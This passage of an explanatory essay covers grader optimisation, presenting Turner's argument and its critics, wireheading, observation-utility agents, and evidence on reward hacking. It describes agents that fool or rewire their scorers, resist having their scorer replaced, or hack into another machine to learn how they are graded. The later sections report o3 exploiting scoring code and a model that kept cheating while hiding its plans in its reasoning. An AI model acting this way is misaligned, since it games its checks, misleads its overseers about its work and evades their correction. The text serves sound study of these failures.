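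The most direct remedy is a check that doesn't depend on the labels, such as a second camera or a sensor on the drawer. The check needs to be tested on the plans the planner chooses, since the original clips might not include any with a blocked view.

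## Agents that pursue the score and agents that pursue the outcome

A robot arm that blocks the camera to get a high rating has found a plan that scores well, which is what its designers built it to do. The remedies so far keep that aim and limit the damage when the scores are wrong. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that designers shouldn't give agents this aim at all.

### Turner's argument against grader optimisation

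Turner considers designs in which an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them. Suppose the designers want diamonds. The grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce, and the designers train the actor to find plans with high ratings. If the training works perfectly, the actor pursues high ratings, and pursues diamonds only as a way of getting them. It would then choose a plan that fools the grader over an honest plan with a lower rating. Turner calls this grader optimisation, and he thinks it fails whatever the grader was meant to measure.

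His example is a mother who wants her son to take school seriously and could give him either of two motives. The son could want to do whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well, or he could want to work hard and behave well.

Both versions of the boy start out studying. Then the first one learns more about how his mother judges plans. She has a crush on the gym teacher and unknowingly gives slightly better ratings to plans that involve being near him, so the boy studies a little less and spends more time around the gym. Once he is clever enough to analyse her judgement in detail, he discovers that drawing certain marks on a blackboard and tilting his head at 63 degrees makes his model of her return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. The second boy has no reason to look for such a trick, because drawing marks on a blackboard is not hard work.

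Anyone who picks the highest of several imperfect ratings suffers from the optimizer's curse. Turner claims that an actor that pursues high ratings suffers far more, because it deliberately looks for errors in the ratings. Suppose the grader badly overrates one plan in 10,000. If a person thinks of three ordinary plans and picks the best, there is about a 0.03% chance that any of the three is badly overrated. An actor that understands the grader can construct an overrated plan directly, however rare such plans are.

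Simpler goals don't seem to help. Turner gives the examples of planting flowers, moving a single strawberry and playing noughts and crosses, and says that a clever enough actor with a wide choice of real-world plans would still exploit the grader. He concludes that the problem comes from the design rather than the complexity of human values. He accepts one exception, a grader that gives 1 point to one exact plan and 0 to everything else. Such a grader can't be fooled, but its designers must already know which plan they want.

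Turner argues that judging a plan stops being easier than inventing one when the actor knows how the grader works and writes plans to exploit it, so he rejects the common hope that this advantage will let a grader keep up with an actor. He was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter, though these are personal estimates not based on experiments. He doesn't expect extra graders to help, since the actor would still want to fool them, and he doubts that anyone could find a suitable base distribution for a quantilizer. He also applies the argument to approval-directed agents like Christiano's Arthur, unless they choose from only a small set of actions.

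### What Turner does not object to

Turner doesn't object to planning, or to rating plans along the way. If you think of five things to do with your brother and pick the one that sounds most fun, you aren't a grader optimiser. You would be one if your only goal in life were to find the plan you would rate as most fun.

Turner tests the distinction on two men called Bill. The first finds his workshop broken into and his diamonds gone. He decides how long to think before acting, considers calling the police, and drops lines of thought that seem unlikely to help. The second wants only to believe that he owns diamonds, so he studies psychology and neuroscience to get better at deceiving himself. The first Bill constantly rates his ideas, but only the second fits Turner's description of a grader optimiser.

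The argument also doesn't count against rating an agent during training. If people give an agent a reward whenever it touches a diamond, the reward strengthens whatever thinking led the agent to the diamond. The agent may come to want diamonds, or something else, without wanting the reward. One of Turner's supporters gave the example of a simulated robot that learns to do a backflip from human ratings. The trained network may do backflips without any step that estimates how people would rate them.

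An agent can also exploit its grading rule without physical tampering. For example, the rule could score a plan by how highly Albert Einstein would rate it after thinking about it for a while. Einstein is dead, so the agent can't bribe or threaten him, but it can still search for a plan that would have fooled him.

### An agent that wants diamonds

Turner's alternative is an agent with values, by which he means learned influences on its decisions. Someone who values candy might reach for it when they see it, plan to get some when they are hungry, and salivate when they hear the word. They would still value candy if they stopped salivating at the word. Turner argues that values therefore don't have to be exact or withstand every possible input, whereas a grader has to avoid serious mistakes on every plan the actor can think of.

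The second boy's friends are talking about a video game at school. He predicts that the conversation will make him daydream about the game in his maths class, so he makes an excuse to leave. He compares futures by how hard he would work in them, not by how highly he would rate his own plan.

An agent that can think about its own thinking has some further protection. It can predict that searching through every possible plan would turn up one that fools it, and that carrying out that plan would produce few diamonds, so it has a reason not to search that way. As another supporter put it, a simple maximiser considers what would happen if it carried out plan X, but never what would happen if it chose its plans by method Y.

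Turner also sketched such an agent in code. It starts with an empty plan and has its world model suggest five changes. It accepts the first one that raises the predicted number of diamonds, and repeats this until it finds no improvement.

### Replies to Turner

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thought that people choose plans more or less by optimising the output of an internal grader, and that a generally intelligent machine would have to do the same. Another critic argued that planning against a score is useful and that, since nobody has a safe substitute, researchers need to make it safe. Turner answered that he wanted to keep planning and drop only the motive of getting high ratings.

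Byrnes also suspected that Turner's real targets were graders that are simple, never change and judge plans only by their results. A grader built from a billion graded patterns could lose a few of them and work as well as before, just as the candy lover can lose a habit. He also doubted that an agent with its own values escapes the problem. Such an agent wants diamonds as it understands them, and its understanding can differ from its designer's. Where it does, the designer will see a loophole in what the agent considers a clever new way to make diamonds.

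After the two talked further, Turner attributed the apparent disagreement to his own unclear writing. He added that grader optimisation means the grader's output is the main or only thing the actor optimises. This makes the claim narrower and easier to defend, because many planners use a grader without having high grades as their goal.

Rohin Shah agreed that the argument matters for agents that search a large space of plans for high predicted ratings, but he objected that Turner had compared a flawed grader with a value already instilled correctly. The mother might instead produce a boy who values difficult challenges, and so takes harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Designers who mistook pictures of diamonds for diamonds could reward the wrong plans and end up with an agent that wants pictures. If they rewarded thoughts of making pretty, transparent rocks, the agent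 might later fill the universe with clear quartz.

Turner replied that values can vary a good deal without disaster. One pupil cares slightly more about grades and another slightly more about learning, and both do well at school. Shah did not dispute that a value can persist after losing a part. He worried about a value directed at the wrong thing, because on Turner's own account the agent's values do the optimising. The candy example doesn't address this worry, because the person in it wants candy throughout.

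Turner drew up a summary of how hard he thought each of them considered the two approaches.

| Step | Grader optimiser: Turner / Shah | Agent with values: Turner / Shah |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the agent the intended motive | Very, very hard / hard | Moderate to hard / hard |
| Choosing a motive that leads to good results | Extremely hard / very hard | Hard / hard |

Shah did not think this settled much. He still had no definition of grader optimisation that included approval-directed agents but excluded Turner's code sketch, which looked to him like an ordinary planner improving a plan against a score. Turner had suggested that his agent uses its diamond-evaluator to judge the predicted future, while a grader optimiser would judge that future by how strongly the evaluator will respond in it. Shah thought even a grader optimiser could turn out well if the evaluator gave low ratings to plans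 that would lead to it being fooled. In both cases something inside the agent has to detect the trick, so he saw the difference as one of degree.

He also argued that either kind of agent can reflect on its mistakes. An agent that values diamonds may find a process that saves energy but adds impurities. To protect its idea of a diamond from its own search for efficiency, it then has to work out whether the product still counts as diamond. The Bill who wants to believe he has diamonds might worry that, with electrodes in his brain, the person enjoying the belief would no longer be him, and research the question first. Shah also sees one advantage in a grader. If the designers don't yet know whether they prefer diamonds or sapphires, the grader can favour plans that help them decide, while an agent with values needs the choice made in training.

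A supporter of Turner's pointed out that rewarding caution helps only if the grader rates some cautious plan above every plan that tricks it. If the best cautious plan gets a 9 and one trick gets a 10, an actor that pursues high ratings will use the trick.

An agent that judges plans by its own values can also be fooled. In another commenter's example, the second boy reads some popular neuroscience, decides that surgery would make him less distractible, and asks a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen, but said the boy would not have gone looking for the mistake. Turner also described how one value could lead a person to misjudge what serves another. Someone who wants a golden laptop may use motivated reasoning and tell himself that buying it would stimulate the economy and so help people.

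Wei Dai, another participant, pressed this further, arguing that people have values of the kind Turner describes and still fall for scams, cults and crazy ideologies. Many of these ideas arise without deliberate deception, when people sincerely try to answer hard questions for themselves. Dai suggested that an AI that did as much thinking as a whole society might come across such ideas just as often. Turner raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are, but maintained that this did not affect his point about agents that seek them out.

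The earlier arithmetic supports Dai. If one plan in 10,000 is badly overrated, a person who considers three plans will almost never encounter one. Over 10,000 such decisions, the chance of encountering at least one is 95%, assuming the plans are independent draws. A reflective agent might do better by avoiding dangerous areas, if it can recognise them.

Dai therefore wanted evaluators that can withstand bad ideas. He compared them to funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. These funders receive proposals written to appeal to them, and they respond by making their evaluations tougher. Turner agreed that they should, because such applicants already exist, but said that someone designing a system from scratch would be foolish to include such applicants.

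In the simulated robot arm experiments, the planner had no model of its scorer and was not trying to fool it, yet hard search still led it to overrated plans. Strong selection is therefore enough to cause harm, as Shah says. Removing the motive to deceive helps because it eliminates the most directed kind of search for errors, but the optimizer's curse remains.

### Scorers in the head and scorers in the world

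One critic complained that Turner had mixed up two kinds of grader. One kind is part of the agent and rates imagined plans before the agent acts. The other is part of the world, such as a person who will see the results or a device that sends rewards, and the agent's actions can change it. Turner answered that his argument needs only the first kind, and he revised his essay to say so.

An agent can fool an internal scorer just by finding a plan that the scorer overrates, and the plan may be harmless. If the scorer is a person or device outside the agent, the agent can also bribe the person, rewire the device or prevent anyone from replacing it. Taking control of one's own reward in this way is called wireheading. Everitt and Hutter (2018) list it among the standard criticisms of reinforcement learning, along with delusion boxes, in which an agent controls what it observes.

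Suppose a robot gets its reward from a box that inspects a room once a day. The box gives 8 points for a tidy room and 1 for an untidy one. The robot could keep the room tidy for ten days and earn 80 points. It could also open the box on the first day, set the output to 100, leave the room untidy and earn 1,000 points over the same ten days. A robot that predicts the box's output and maximises the total will open the box.

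Daniel Dewey proposed a different arrangement, called an observation-utility agent. It doesn't treat the box's future output as something to predict and maximise. It takes the scoring rule it has now and applies that rule to the futures it predicts. If $\theta_t$ stands for the box's settings on day $t$ and $s_t$ for the state of the world, the two agents maximise

$$E\Big[\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t)\Big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad E\Big[\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(s_t)\Big]$$

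The only difference is the subscript on $\theta$. The second agent scores every future day by today's settings, so ten days with a rewired box and an untidy room are worth 10 points. Ten days with a tidy room are still worth 80, so the robot leaves the box alone.

Dewey extended this to agents that are unsure what they should value. Such an agent keeps several candidate utility functions, and it weights each by its probability given everything that has happened in the predicted future, $h$:

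$$\sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

Suppose a robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want her books sorted by size or by colour. The right order is worth 10, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking her subtracts 1. Guessing is worth 5 on average and asking is worth 9, so the robot asks. But someone still has to specify what counts as evidence of her preference. If the robot accepts any answer as proof, and sorting by colour is less work, it may gain by pestering her until she says "colour".

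Everitt and colleagues applied the same principle to reinforcement learning under the name current-reward-function optimisation. At each step, the agent plans with the reward function it has at that moment. If its designers change the function, the agent plans with the new one from then on, but it never counts a change as a gain just because the new function would give higher rewards.

### What judging by today's scorer leaves unsolved

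An observation-utility agent gains nothing by altering its scorer, but it can still raise its score by altering the scorer's input, as the tidying robot does when it turns its camera to the wall.

The method doesn't solve Turner's problem either, as he points out. The boy who wants good ratings can apply his present model of his mother directly to each possible future, as Dewey recommends, and the marks on the blackboard will still get a rating of 10 million. The robot arm's planner also used a fixed network to score predicted states, and this didn't protect it from the network's errors.

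An agent that judges plans by its current scorer also has a reason to stop people from replacing that scorer, as with the bookshelf robot, whether the change is a good correction or sabotage. An agent that plans as though its scorer will never change has no such reason, but it won't protect the scorer from accidents either.

Giving an agent direct access to the right rule is also hard. If the reward depends on whether a person will be pleased, the agent has to learn to predict this, and a learned prediction brings back the errors that the designers wanted to avoid. In one exchange, Abram Demski remarked that learning the reward function is asking for trouble, and that writing it by hand is too. The other person described a compromise in which a separate routine edits the agent's values whenever the agent does something good or bad. The agent judges plans by its current values, so it doesn't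 automatically have an incentive to wirehead, but it may have one to interfere with the editing.

All of this assumes that designers choose how the agent uses its scorer, but they don't program this in a large neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Training might produce an agent that pursues the task, one that pursues the reward, or one with a collection of habits that fits neither description.

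### Agents that attend to their scorer

Some recent systems act on information about how people or programs will score them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 and other leading models had exploited the scoring code in some of its tasks. In one test of program speed, o3 pursued the score by finding the correct answer that the scoring code had already computed and returning it instead of doing the calculation. When METR asked whether this was what the user wanted, o3 answered no, so it could evidently distinguish the score from the intended result.

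Exploits like this make it hard to measure what an agent can do. If an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks properly and passes 20 more by exploiting the scorer, its success rate is 60% or 40%, depending on whether the testers count the exploits as successes.

An agent could also go well beyond its task to learn about its scorer, for example by breaking into another computer during a coding test to find out how the scoring program works. Such an agent would resemble the boy who studies his mother's judgement, but it wouldn't necessarily want a high score for its own sake. An agent that wants to do a vaguely described task correctly may also want to know what the scorer checks.

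### Why behaviour does not settle the aim

In the computer game CoinRun, a character runs through obstacles to reach a coin. If the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, an agent that pursues the coin and an agent that pursues the right-hand end will behave identically. If the coin is then moved, the first agent will go to the coin and the second will still go to the right-hand end. One of Turner's supporters used this example to argue that what matters is which facts an agent's decisions depend on, because past behaviour doesn't show what the agent will do when facts that were always true together no longer are.

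As evidence, good behaviour has the same weakness. The mother's two boys both studied hard at first, and they differed only once one of them could fool her. An agent that pursues ratings will do honest work as long as it can't find a better way to get them.

Exploiting an evaluator doesn't prove that an agent wants high ratings. AlphaEvolve's programs repeatedly exploited their evaluators because the search kept whatever scored well, but a program that returns a fake list doesn't want anything. A language model that writes special cases to pass its tests may be repeating a habit that training rewarded, or it may want the program to work and believe that passing the tests is what its user needs. More generally, Shah's construction shows that any behaviour is consistent with some utility function.

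Experiments can narrow the possibilities by separating the score from the outcome. Three simple coding agents might respond as follows.

| Situation | Wants a high score | Wants a working program | Has a habit of exploiting tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests have a loophole | Uses it | Writes proper code | Uses it if it looks familiar |
| The tests won't count | Loses interest | Writes proper code | May still use the loophole |
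| Proper code would fail a faulty test | Writes code that passes | Writes proper code and reports the fault | Depends on its training |

Real agents may mix all three. A capable agent may also detect that the researchers are testing it, and their opinion then becomes another score to pursue. If it pursues that score, it will write proper code and report the fault.

Researchers can also look at the reasoning that many models write before they act. OpenAI researchers reported in March 2025 that the reasoning of a model in training often included explicit plans to cheat on its coding tests. When they penalised the model for writing such plans, it learned to leave them out and went on cheating. Such plans are therefore useful evidence, but their absence means much less once training has penalised the model for writing them.
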